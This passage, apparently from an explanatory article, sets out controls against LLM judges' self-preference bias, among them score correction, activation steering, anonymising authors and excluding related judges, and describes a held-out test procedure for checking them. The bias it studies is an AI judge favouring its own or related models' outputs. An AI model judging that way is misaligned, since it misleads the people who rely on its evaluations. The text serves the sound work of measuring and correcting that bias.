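| Correct scores with UDA | Correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 | A plain average reached 0.89; a shared bias can spread |
| Steer activations | Preferences moved towards an unbiased average | May cost deserved wins; needs access to the model |
| Tell a résumé screener to ignore authorship | Preference for AI summaries 17% to 62% lower | At least 30 points remained |
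| Hide developers' names | Removed the bias of two coding agents towards certain labels | Doesn't help if the judge recognises the product or method |
| Exclude related judges | Stops direct self-preference and family preference | May leave weaker judges; hidden links can remain |

An organiser who tries several controls and keeps the best one will probably overestimate how well it works. Suppose ten controls have no effect, and each measured change has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the ten will seem to reduce the bias by about 4.6 points on average. Even when the chosen control does work, its measured effect is likely to be too high.

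The remedy is to choose the control on one set of questions and test it on another:

1. Before trying any controls, divide the questions at random into a selection set and a test set. Keep all the answers to a question in the same set.
2. Use only the selection set to choose the control and settle its details, such as the wording of a prompt or the strength of a vector.
3. Write down what would count as success. For example, the surplus over stand-ins must fall by at least half, and accuracy must not fall by more than 2 points.
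4. Run the judge on the test set once with the control and once without it.
5. Report the surplus and the accuracy on three kinds of pairs: those where the judge's own answer is better, those where it is worse, and those by two other models.
6. If the control fails, collect new test questions before trying another.

The test set has to be large enough to detect the reduction that the success criterion requires. If the control's effect on the surplus varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 3 points with 100 losing answers and 1.5 with 400. A reduction of 5 points would be hard to confirm with 100 answers but fairly clear with 400.

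Testing a control on new questions also doesn't show that it will work with new models. Zhang and colleagues tested UDA on new requests, but with the same ten candidates and judges. If an evaluation will rank future models, the test set should include some models that weren't used to choose the control. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating bias checks over time because judges can change between versions. Any control fitted to an older version should be retested for the same reason.
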